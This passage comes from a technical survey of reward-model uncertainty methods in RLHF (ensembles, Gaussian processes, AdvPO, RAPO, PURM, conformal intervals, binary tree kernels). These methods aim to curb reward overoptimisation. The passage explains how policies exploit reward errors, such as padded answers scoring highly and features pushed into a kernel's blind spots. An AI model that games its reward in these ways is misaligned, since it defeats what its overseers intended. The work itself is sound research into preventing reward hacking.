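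The shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If every list were actually one point worse and every member overrated lists by one more point, the scores would not change. Detecting the error requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact checker.

If the outside measure is imperfect, subtracting it from every member's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, and this noise looks just like an error that the members share. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent. They calculate one set of estimated errors from each measure and take the covariance between the two sets, in which the noise cancels on average. They consider this most credible when the measures work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two closely related language models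 are likely to make the same mistakes.

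## Language model training with a computed reward variance

A Gaussian process (GP) needs only one trained model to estimate reward variance, while an ensemble needs several. The GP requires little enough computation to be practical in language model training when its inputs are the features from the language model's last layer.

### The variance as a quadratic form

As in Cercola and colleagues' method, the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(x, y) of the last-layer features. Bayesian linear regression treats the features as fixed and the weights w as uncertain. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s², any set of rewards is jointly Gaussian. The covariance between the rewards of two responses with features φ and φ′ is

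k(φ, φ′) = s² φ·φ′

The reward is therefore a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

Now suppose people have rated n responses with features φ₁, …, φₙ, and each rating yᵢ has noise variance σₙ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density of w is

−|w|²/(2s²) − Σ (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)²/(2σₙ²)

The part that is quadratic in w is −½wᵀ(I/s² + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ/σₙ²)w. In a Gaussian density with covariance matrix C, this part is −½wᵀC⁻¹w, so C is the inverse of the matrix in brackets. Setting λ = σₙ²/s² gives

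M = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

C = σₙ² M⁻¹

Var[r(x, y)] = σₙ² φᵀM⁻¹φ

The variance is a quadratic form in the features, and the covariance between two rewards is σₙ² φᵀM⁻¹φ′. The general GP formula gives the same values but requires inverting an n × n matrix. M is smaller, with one row per feature, and engineers can invert it once, before policy training starts.

Suppose there are two features, λ and σₙ are both 1, and people have rated 99 responses, all with features (1, 0). M is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The reward of a new response has a standard deviation of 0.1 if its features are (1, 0), and 1 if they are (0, 1), because none of the rated responses has a nonzero second feature. Doubling a response's features doubles the standard deviation of its reward, whereas under the squared-exponential kernel the standard deviation never exceeds its prior value.

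If a response is unusual in a way that the network does not encode, its features resemble those of the training data and this variance is small. Deep kernels can have the same weakness.

### Optimising against the least favourable weights

Cercola and colleagues used a last-layer variance to choose questions. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use one to restrain the policy. They call their method AdvPO. It rests on a theorem for infinitely wide networks: with probability 1 − δ, the estimated reward of a response differs from the true reward by at most

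b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) + constant

The first term comes from errors in the last-layer weights, and b is larger when δ is smaller. The constant covers errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response, so their method does not account for these errors.

They build M from every response in the comparison data, chosen or rejected, as if people had rated each one separately. But a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. If a feature always has the same value in both responses to a prompt, no number of comparisons can determine its weight, yet M grows with every pair and makes the weight look well known. The error is harmless if the policy's responses are measured against other responses to the same prompts, because the feature then cancels.

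The confidence set contains every weight vector w for which (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b², where ŵ is the trained weight vector. It is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions with more data. In the example with b = 1, the first weight can differ from its estimate by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1.

AdvPO looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in this set. It measures the policy's reward relative to a collection of reference responses, such as the ones people preferred in the training data. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of the reference responses. The problem is

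max over π of min over w of [w·g − β KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The inner minimum has the same form as the worst case over an ellipsoid that gives the percentile policy, with M⁻¹ in place of Σ and b in place of z. The least favourable weights are

w = ŵ − cM⁻¹g, with c = b/√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and the policy's lowest possible gain over the reference responses is

ŵ·g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Suppose the estimated weights are (1, 1.5), b = 1 and g = (1, 0.5). The estimated gain is 1.75 and the lowest gain is 1.24. The least favourable weights are 0.98 and 0.52, so the more certain weight barely changes and the other falls by about two thirds. PPO can use these weights as an ordinary reward function, recalculating them as the policy changes.

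The correction to a single response's score is −cφᵀM⁻¹g, which can be positive or negative. In the example, responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a standard deviation of 1.005, but AdvPO lowers the first score by 1.00 and raises the second by 0.96. It does this because the policy has already moved towards high values of the second feature, and the response with features (1, −1) would move it back.

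A variance penalty on each separate response does not account for this cancellation. Leaving the reference responses aside, a policy that gives those two responses equally often has average features (1, 0), so the standard deviation of its average reward is 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each response's reward would penalise the policy ten times as much as subtracting one from the average reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the same b, the penalty on the average is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. They take this as evidence that AdvPO is more effective, but a smaller b would also make separate penalties less pessimistic.

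### What the reference responses do

The worst-case comparison uses the reference responses as its baseline, so a policy whose average features match theirs has no penalty. Without this baseline, g would be the policy's average features, and the penalty would include uncertainty about features that every sensible response has. Any policy with a positive lowest gain beats the reference responses under every weight vector in the set.

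Zhang and colleagues show that including the reference responses adds a term that pulls the policy towards them. They argue that this pull is in a good direction as long as the reference responses have a positive true reward on average. But a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so whether its average is positive has no fixed meaning. It is more useful to require that the reference responses be good enough that improving on them is worthwhile.

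In theory, the designer chooses δ and computes b from it. Zhang and colleagues instead tried four values of b² from 1 to 15 and kept the one that stopped uncertainty from rising late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The set they used therefore has no known probability of containing the true weights.

### How AdvPO performed

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset of 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. In the first test, they labelled the comparisons with 13-billion-parameter gold reward models, corrupted 30 per cent of the labels, and trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on these labels. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke overoptimisation.

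Under PPO, the reward model's score kept rising while the gold reward eventually fell. Under AdvPO, the policy stayed close to its starting point and its gold reward stayed high. Neither method had a KL penalty, so this test does not show whether AdvPO does better than PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty.

The last-layer variance rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, about the same total size as the single reward model, tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR. Increasing the ensemble to five members did not fix this.

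The second test used reward models trained on human preferences and a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses twice, with the order swapped the second time, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows the share of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic HH, 200 prompts | TL;DR, 100 prompts |
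|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% won, 20% lost | 75% won, 18% lost |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% won, 25% lost | 55% won, 39% lost |
| Last-layer variance, separate penalties | 36% won, 24.5% lost | 67% won, 30% lost |
| Ensemble of three, separate penalties | 43% won, 30.5% lost | 77% won, 20% lost |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% won, 30.5% lost | 74% won, 17% lost |

On TL;DR, AdvPO led PPO by 57 points but led PPO with reference responses by only 16. Much of its advantage over PPO therefore seems to come from the reference responses, and the 16-point lead, a split of 55 to 39 on 100 prompts, could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on Anthropic HH to the uneven quality of that dataset's reference responses.

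The choice of the final model also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the version with the highest validation reward. For AdvPO, they kept one with a high validation reward whose uncertainty was no longer rising. Applying the same rule to PPO would have shown how much the training objective contributed.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on the same features, using 2,000 randomly chosen training points. This variance also rose with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. On Anthropic HH, it behaved much like the last-layer variance. On TL;DR, it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 of PPO, when the two rewards still agreed and the last-layer variance had barely changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore preferred the linear version.

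A GP's variance measures how far a response is from the training data, but a reward model can still be accurate far from that data. The small sample may also have contributed, since a response close to the full training set can be far from 2,000 points drawn from it. The linear kernel did better in this comparison, but it also defines a Gaussian process.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Adam Yang, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extend the uncertainty beyond the last layer. They fine-tune a reward model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, then apply the Laplace approximation to those matrices. The features of each response are in effect the derivatives of its reward with respect to all the added weights, and the variance is again a quadratic form. Lowering scores according to this uncertainty reduced overoptimisation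 in best-of-n sampling.

### Weighting policy changes by the reward covariance

A reward covariance can also determine how far each response's probability should move. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, study the risk that training leaves a policy no better than it was at the start. They assume that the estimated reward vector R is Gaussian, with covariance Σ and a mean equal to the true reward vector r*. The covariance therefore describes how the estimate varies between training runs around a fixed true reward, whereas a posterior describes uncertainty about the true reward after one set of data.

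Let Δ be the change in the occupancy vector from the starting policy to the trained one. The policy maximises R·Δ subject to a limit on its movement:

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ε

The matrix H determines which changes use up most of the allowance. The identity matrix treats all changes alike. For small changes, a KL limit corresponds to a diagonal H whose entries are the reciprocals of the starting probabilities. Banerjee and colleagues prove that H = Σ gives the lowest risk of any positive definite matrix, as long as the steps are small enough that no probability reaches zero. Apart from the requirement that the changes for each prompt sum to zero, the argument is short:

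1. The best change is Δ = cH⁻¹R, where ε determines the positive number c.
2. The true gain is r*·Δ = c v·R, with v = H⁻¹r*.
3. Since v·R is Gaussian with mean v·r* and variance vᵀΣv, the probability that the gain is zero or negative is Φ(−v·r*/√(vᵀΣv)).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio in step 3 is largest when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹r*, which is what H = Σ produces.

The number c cancels, so within this range a smaller step reduces the size of a loss but not the probability of one.

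If the errors are independent, the change in each response's probability is proportional to (R − a)/σ², where a is the prompt's average reward weighted by 1/σ². For the same estimated advantage, doubling the standard deviation σ cuts the change to a quarter. The rule shrinks uncertain advantages and disadvantages equally, as Xu and colleagues' division by u does.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three equally likely responses, the worst of which has by far the most uncertain reward. Ignoring the variances leaves a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than the starting policy, and using them reduces that chance to 0.15 per cent.

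A reduction this large requires very unequal variances. For example, if the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2 and the standard deviations are 3.6, 0.12 and 0.12, the risk is 39 per cent under the unweighted rule and 0.16 per cent under the weighted rule. The unweighted rule often moves probability to the first response because of the error in its estimated reward, which is typically thirty times as large as the other errors. The weighted rule almost ignores that response and relies on the two accurate estimates.

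In the larger simulations, the benefit of weighting depended on how much the variances differed. When all the variances were equal, the two rules were identical. When the largest variance was 50 times the smallest, the risk was 3.4 per cent without weighting and 0.8 per cent with it. Estimating the variances from five simulated reward models raised the weighted rule's risk to 2.3 per cent, and estimating them from only three raised it to 5.2 per cent, which was worse than not weighting.

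### From the theorem to PPO

The theorem does not cover realistic language model training. The largest step it allows depends on the square of the smallest probability of any whole response, which is too small to represent in ordinary precision. Matching the reward to a KL limit would also require dividing it by each response's starting probability. For a typical prompt, that probability varied by a factor of about e⁵⁶ among 16 responses, so the least likely response would dominate the update.

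Banerjee and colleagues therefore keep PPO's usual KL penalty and replace the reward with (*R* − *a*)/*σ*². They call this version RAPO. Because PPO samples only one response per prompt, they calculate *a* over a batch of prompts. They estimate *σ*² from an ensemble of 20 linear heads on one 1-billion-parameter model and ignore covariances between responses.

With linear heads on shared features, the ensemble's variance is φᵀSφ, where S is the sample covariance matrix of the heads' weights. This is a quadratic form, like the GP variance, and S could also supply the missing covariances. But the weights of 20 heads can vary in at most 19 directions in a space of 2,048 features, and S gives zero variance in any direction perpendicular to those.

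The heads' scores also differ in ways that do not affect preferences. Banerjee and colleagues measured this with a separate ensemble of ten heads. On reasoning questions, the better response's score had a median variance of 4.44, but the difference between the better and worse responses' scores had a median variance of 0.01. RAPO divides by the variance of the score, so it may shrink updates on prompts where the heads agree about which response is better.

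In the PPO experiments, each trained policy used one head as its reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward. The table shows the share of policies that were no better than the starting policy, at the tightest and loosest KL limits tested.

| Training reward | Pythia-1.4B, KL 0.5 | Pythia-1.4B, KL 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL 0.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL 8 |
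|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Estimated reward − 0.1σ² | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

RAPO had a clear advantage for Qwen at every limit and for Pythia at loose limits. Each percentage comes from fewer than 80 policies, but the gap for Qwen is far too large to be due to chance. The individual heads predicted only 58.6 per cent of human preferences correctly on average, so the experiment tests RAPO with very noisy rewards. The variance penalty hardly changed the risk, but Banerjee and colleagues used the weight that had worked best for Coste and colleagues, whose ensemble may have had a different scale. Even a tiny improvement counted as a success, so the results do not show which method produced the best policies.

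### A variance from a second output

A neural network can also predict a variance directly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, add a second output to a reward model, so that it gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They call the model PURM. It predicts a comparison by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both reward distributions:

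P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[1 / (1 + exp(−z))], with z ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²)

Fitting a recorded choice usually lowers the variances if the response with the higher mean won and raises them if it lost. The variances therefore become large where labels contradict the means, which happens when raters disagree. They mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. In contrast, φᵀM⁻¹φ measures epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with every rating of a similar response, whatever the rating is.

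Sun and colleagues do not use σ itself as the penalty. They calculate how much each response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses and subtract a multiple of the average overlap. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²))

With σ = 1, the overlap is 0.88 if the means differ by 1 and 0.14 if they differ by 4. A response with an exceptionally high mean therefore gets a smaller penalty than an average one with the same σ, even if the high mean is a mistake. Sun and colleagues use a penalty weight of 10, so the penalties in these two cases differ by about 7.5 units of reward.

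The researchers tested whether the measure responds to inconsistent labels by reversing a growing share of the training comparisons. PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should if it measures disagreement. An ensemble's variance did not follow this pattern, but it wouldn't be expected to, because it estimates the effect of limited data. The test also provides little evidence about σ itself, because contradictory labels pull the means together, which increases the overlap even if σ stays the same.

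PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while an ensemble's was similar across all of them. Nothing in the training objective makes σ increase on inputs unlike the training data, so this result depends on how the network happens to generalise.

In PPO training of a 3-billion-parameter policy, another language model compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7 per cent after 960 steps with PURM, 50.3 per cent after 896 steps with the minimum of a five-member ensemble, and 49.1 per cent after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. Penalising σ directly did worse than penalising the overlap. PURM delayed the decline and raised the peak, but these peak figures don't show that it prevented overoptimisation.

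### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale of a predicted variance

Suppose two responses have mean rewards 2 apart, and the difference z between their rewards has a standard deviation of 2. Under PURM's formula, the response with the higher mean is preferred 78 per cent of the time, about the same as if the means were 1.24 apart and z had no variance. A single pair is not enough to distinguish a clear preference with noisy raters from a weaker preference, so the model has to rely on patterns across many pairs.

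*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that even unlimited comparisons are not enough in a closely related model, in which the probability that y₁ wins is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

As in the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons don't determine an additive constant. Here they also don't determine the common scale of the means and standard deviations, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally. PURM's logistic curve sets a scale in principle, but it has little influence when the predicted variances are large.

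With a variance penalty, the ranking of responses can change with the scale of the reward, which the comparisons do not determine. Suppose response A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and response B has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 0.59. Doubling all four numbers fits the comparisons equally well, but the scores become 1.00 and 1.16, so B now ranks first. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation instead keeps the ranking the same, because doubling the means and standard deviations doubles both scores.

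The solution in the paper is to add two labels for each response, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. These are the anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of passing them, and let zₖ be the number for which Φ(zₖ) = qₖ. The model implies that μ − τₖ = σzₖ for each threshold, and solving the two equations gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

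For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements place a response above −1 and 16 per cent place it above 1, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so μ = 0 and σ = 1. With shares of 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would determine only the ratio (μ − τ)/σ.

The proof assumes that each label comes from a random judgement of the response. In the experiments, each label came from comparing the response's score with the two thresholds, and the scores came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. A fixed score always gives the same labels, so these labels can't show how much people disagree. Any spread the model learns from them partly reflects its own errors in predicting the scores.

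The anchors improved the reward models in most tests. In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 73.2 to 82.1 per cent. The anchors also added knowledge from a strong external scorer, which the models without anchors lacked, so the gain did not come only from fixing the scale. In PPO training, the model without anchors degraded quickly, while those with anchors remained stable.

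### Conformal intervals

Another way to calibrate uncertainty is to check it against held-out ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating instead of a mean and a variance. It then uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of prediction intervals until they contain a chosen share of held-out ratings, here 90 per cent. On average, the intervals also contain that share of ratings for new responses from the same source, even if the ratings are not Gaussian. The intervals cover individual ratings, so they are wide when raters disagree as well as when the model lacks data.

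The method uses the widths in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so one large reward error can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example of four responses, the reward model gives a padded answer 20 and a good, brief one 8. The group's mean is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

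The remedy is to treat each interval's width as measurement noise:

1. Convert each response's width into a noise variance vᵢ.
2. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. The remainder, S, estimates the variance of the true rewards.
3. Replace the advantage with S/(S + vᵢ) × (rᵢ − mean)/√S.

If vᵢ is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. The good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because step 3 still subtracts the distorted mean of 9. The method thus limits the reward for padding, but the policy still learns to avoid the good answer. Giving uncertain rewards less weight in the mean would address this. Step 1 also makes the noise variance four times too large, because it divides the full width of the interval by a Gaussian multiplier that applies to half the width.

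The experiments measured how accurately the model predicted ratings in the half of the test data where it was most confident. The predictions explained 54.3 per cent of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4 per cent on UltraFeedback and 98.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent. The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper doesn't report training a policy with the new advantages. The coverage guarantee also weakens during such training, because the policy's responses increasingly differ from the held-out ones.

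### Caution when picking the best of n

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* does test the effect of caution on the choice of responses. In best-of-n sampling, it ranks responses by a quantile of the predicted reward distribution:

μ + σΦ⁻¹(q)

The q-quantile of the reward is the mean at q = 0.5 and the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations at q = 0.1. The policy had 1 billion parameters, the reward model 3 billion and the gold reward model 13 billion. Over 500 prompts, selecting responses by lower quantiles gave higher average gold rewards.

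A penalty on σ could help even if σ measures only disagreement between raters. Disagreement alone gives an agent that maximises average reward no reason for caution, but it makes the mean reward harder to estimate. In the earlier example with a single noisy rating, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 4 raises the posterior variance of the reward from 0.20 to 0.80. Picking the highest of many scores favours responses whose mean rewards are overestimated, and these errors tend to be largest where ratings are noisiest. The penalty could correct for this bias. If it does, the best penalty should shrink as the number of ratings per response grows, but the experiment did not vary that number.

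## Why Gaussian processes are hard to use as reward models

AdvPO keeps its Gaussian process small by using a linear kernel on a network's last layer. A squared-exponential kernel can represent many more reward functions, and the GP's variance then rises away from the data, but it needs the full kernel matrix, with a row and a column for every judgement. A designer who fits an exact GP with such a kernel to 100,000 ratings, and queries it at every step of policy training, would need a matrix with 10 billion entries.

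### The cost of 100,000 judgements

With 100,000 training points, the kernel matrix has 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 80 GB in double precision. That would fill the entire memory of the larger version of Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre GPU. GPUs with less memory reach their limit sooner. *Applying Machine Learning Methods to Laser Acceleration of Protons* (2025) reports that a GPU ran out of memory beyond about 40,000 training points.

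Most software factorises the matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose, which takes about n³/3 operations, here 3 × 10¹⁴. An A100 performs roughly 10¹³ double-precision operations per second, so this takes about half a minute. The designer also has to choose the length-scale and the other kernel settings. According to *GpFlash* (2026), the most popular method is still to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data. Each new setting changes the matrix, which then has to be factorised again, so a hundred trials take nearly an hour.

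Once the data and settings are fixed, one factorisation is enough for all later predictions, as *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points out. Computing the mean then takes little work, but the variance for each new response requires solving a triangular system, which takes about n², or 10¹⁰, operations. Computing a last-layer variance with 2,048 features takes about 2,400 times fewer operations.

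A language model with 5 billion parameters also performs about 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out an exact GP. But GPUs are much slower in double precision than in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models use, and the matrix has to fit in memory alongside the policy and the reward network.

The amount of computation also depends on the kind of penalty. If each training step samples 512 responses, penalising each one separately takes 512 solves, but penalising the uncertainty of their average reward takes one, because the designer can average the 512 columns of kernel values before solving. The same solve gives the covariance of each response with the average, which is all the designer needs to compute the least favourable reward function.

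Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, never store the whole matrix. They solve the equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses the matrix only to multiply vectors, and they compute the matrix in slices that they discard after use. On eight GPUs, they trained an exact GP on 1.3 million points in 72 minutes. After a further 3.4 hours of preparation, a single GPU could return 1,000 means and variances in under a second. The preparation depends on the data, so a designer who keeps collecting judgements has to repeat it.

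*gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) uses kernels that give exactly zero covariance for many pairs of inputs, so the covariance matrix is mostly zeros. They used 1,024 A100 GPUs to apply the method to 10 million temperature measurements, and estimated that a full training run would take about a week. Those measurements densely cover a three-dimensional space. In eight-dimensional housing data, the points were sparser and the zeros were harder to find.

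### Inducing points

Most large-scale methods instead summarise the data with the function's values at a small number m of inputs, called inducing points. With m = 1,000, the stored matrix shrinks to 0.8 GB and a variance query takes about 10⁶ operations, ten thousand times fewer than before.

The simplest version replaces the kernel with

k(x, Z) K_ZZ⁻¹ k(Z, x′)

where Z is the set of inducing points and K_ZZ is their kernel matrix. This gives inputs far from every inducing point almost no variance. If the only inducing point is at x = 0, the prior standard deviation at x = 3 falls from 1 to 0.011. A pessimistic agent would then treat the least familiar inputs as the safest. Later methods add the missing variance back when they make predictions. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) gives the formula for one of them, the fully independent training conditional (FITC).

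Restoring the variance in this way does not always help at the inducing points. Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, show that a popular variational method treats inducing points as "virtual observations", so it can report almost no uncertainty at an inducing point with no data nearby. They add that such points become more likely as the number of dimensions grows.

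For instance, in the running example, suppose the only rating is 1 at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.01, and the only inducing point is at x = 1. While fitting, the variational method treats the reward at x = 0 as exactly 0.607 times the reward at x = 1, so to fit the rating of 1, it estimates the reward at x = 1 as about 1.6.

| Method | Mean reward at x = 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
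| Exact GP | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Variational, inducing point at x = 1 | 1.61 | 0.16 |

The approximation confidently ranks an unrated input above the rated one. Moving the inducing point to x = 0 would fix this example, but 1,000 inducing points cannot be close to all of 100,000 rated inputs spread over many dimensions.

Inducing points also distort the estimate of noise, which in a reward model stands for disagreement between raters. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) compares FITC with the variational method. On 100 points from a standard test problem, FITC's estimate of the noise was practically zero, whereas the full GP estimated a standard deviation of 0.274. The variational method is biased towards overestimating noise. In a reward model, FITC would thus make raters appear to agree when they don't, and the variational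 method may treat real differences in quality as disagreement. Bauer and colleagues warn that methods that choose questions by separating noise from reducible uncertainty will fail under FITC.

The approximations lose accuracy as well. Wang and colleagues found that exact GPs had the lowest error on ten of twelve datasets. On three datasets where they varied the amount of training data, an exact GP trained on less than a quarter of the data beat both approximations trained on all of it. But exact GPs gave the test data the highest likelihood on only five of the twelve datasets. This likelihood depends on the predicted variance as well as the mean, so removing the approximation improves the mean more reliably than it improves the variance.

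Wenger and colleagues offer an approximation whose variance is never lower than the exact GP's for given kernel settings. It in effect conditions an exact GP on a limited number of weighted sums of the ratings, and discarding information can only raise a GP's variance. They trained it on 1.8 million points in a few hours on one GPU. A pessimistic agent could use the approximation's variance more safely, although the guarantee does not cover a badly chosen kernel.

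### Binary tree kernels

Michael Cohen developed a faster kernel for pessimistic agents. His thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), studies an idealised agent that learns with a mentor's help. He proves that, for any given new event the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing it. A practical version needs good uncertainty estimates that take little compute, and the thesis presents the kernel as a way to get them.

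Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, define the kernel in three steps:

1. Rescale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and write it as a binary fraction with a limited number of bits.
2. Arrange the bits of all the features in one fixed order.
3. Add up a weight wᵢ for every i such that the two inputs agree on all of their first i bits. The total is their covariance.

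For example, suppose a single feature has four bits, each with a weight of 0.25. The value 0.51 becomes 1000 and 0.74 becomes 1011, so they share two leading bits and have a covariance of 0.5. The value 0.49 becomes 0111, which shares no leading bits with 1000, so 0.49 and 0.51 have a covariance of zero although they are almost equal. Choosing the order of the bits during training and averaging over several trees reduces the effect of these boundaries when there are many features.

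The kernel is fast because inputs that share their first i bits form a group, and each group splits into smaller ones at the next bit. The kernel matrix is therefore a sum of simple blocks, one for each group, and the algorithm inverts it one level at a time, starting with the smallest groups. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and storage is proportional to n. For 100,000 ratings with 150 bits each, the algorithm stores a few arrays of 15 million numbers, which take less than 1 GB in total.

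Cohen and colleagues tested the kernel on the same twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues used. An ensemble of 20 trees had the highest test likelihood on six datasets and the lowest error on five, including ties. The table shows some of the results. The exact GP in the table has a shared length scale and was trained by conjugate gradients.

| Dataset | Points | Error, tree ensemble | Error, exact GP | Error, 1,024 inducing points |
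|---|---|---|---|---|
| HouseElectric | 1,311,539 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| 3DRoad | 278,319 | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.481 |
| Kin40K | 25,600 | 0.580 | 0.099 | 0.268 |

On HouseElectric, the trees took two hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 9.6 hours for the exact GP, but on Kin40K their error was almost six times the exact GP's. Cohen and colleagues know of no good way to find out which kernel will suit a dataset other than trying both.

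These were ordinary regression datasets with at most 385 features, while reward models can have thousands. With more than 150 features, the paper's settings keep one bit per feature, which records only whether the feature is above or below the middle of its range. Inputs that agree on every bit have the same predicted reward and variance. An agent could then push a feature from just above the middle to its maximum without changing either.

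### Distances and length-scales

The remaining problems come from the kernel's assumptions, so more computing power would not solve them. Most kernels measure similarity by distance, and Noack and colleagues note that distances in high-dimensional spaces fall within a narrow range. If each response has 2,048 features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance between two responses is 64, and about 95 per cent of pairs are between 62 and 66 apart.

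With a length-scale of 10, the squared-exponential kernel gives almost every pair of responses a correlation of about one in a billion, so rating one response provides almost no information about the others. With a length-scale of 64, almost every pair has a correlation of about 0.6. The ratings then establish the average reward, but the predicted reward for each new response still has a standard deviation of about 0.63. In both cases, a penalty for uncertainty is nearly the same for every new response, so it hardly affects which one the agent chooses.

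Real features are far from independent, so some responses do have close neighbours. For these responses, a length-scale that is too long makes the model overconfident. In the running example, with a noiseless rating of 1 at x = 0, suppose the true length-scale is 1 but the model uses 3. At x = 1, the model predicts a reward of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.32, but the correct values are 0.61 and 0.80. The predicted chance of a negative reward is therefore 0.2 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

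The model's variance does not reflect this, because the usual practice, as Bauer and colleagues describe it, is to find the best kernel settings and then make predictions as if they were known. Suppose that length-scales of 1 and 3 are equally plausible. Averaging over both gives a standard deviation of 0.63 at x = 1, almost twice the value with the length-scale fixed at 3. Unlike the variance of a GP with fixed settings, the variance from averaging also changes when the data are surprising. If the rating had been 5, the means predicted at x = 1 with the two length-scales would have differed more, and the standard deviation would have risen to 1.04. But averaging over settings requires a separate factorisation for each one.

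*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* notes that the policy's responses move outside the reward model's training data during policy training. This makes a bad fit more likely to matter. A GP's variance rises as responses move away from the training data, but how fast it rises depends on the length-scale fitted to that data. If quality varied slowly across the training responses but changes abruptly across the new ones, the variance rises too slowly.

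New ratings help, and adding 1,000 of them to the existing factorisation takes only about 3 per cent as much computation as redoing it. But refitting the length-scale, or retraining the network that supplies the features, changes every entry of the kernel matrix and requires factorising it from scratch.

### The prior mean as a safety choice

Noack et al. and Bauer et al. both set the prior mean to zero "without loss of generality", which is algebraically correct because a modeller can first subtract any chosen mean function from the data. In a reward model, however, the prior mean is the reward the agent expects from things nobody has rated.

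Suppose the only observation in the running example is a reward of −1 at x = 0. With a prior mean of zero, the GP predicts about −0.01 at x = 3. An agent that maximises the mean therefore moves away from the data, because it expects a higher reward where it has observed nothing. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −1.00 at x = 0 and −1.01 at x = 3, so the agent only slightly prefers x = 0, and a slightly smaller penalty would make it prefer x = 3 again.

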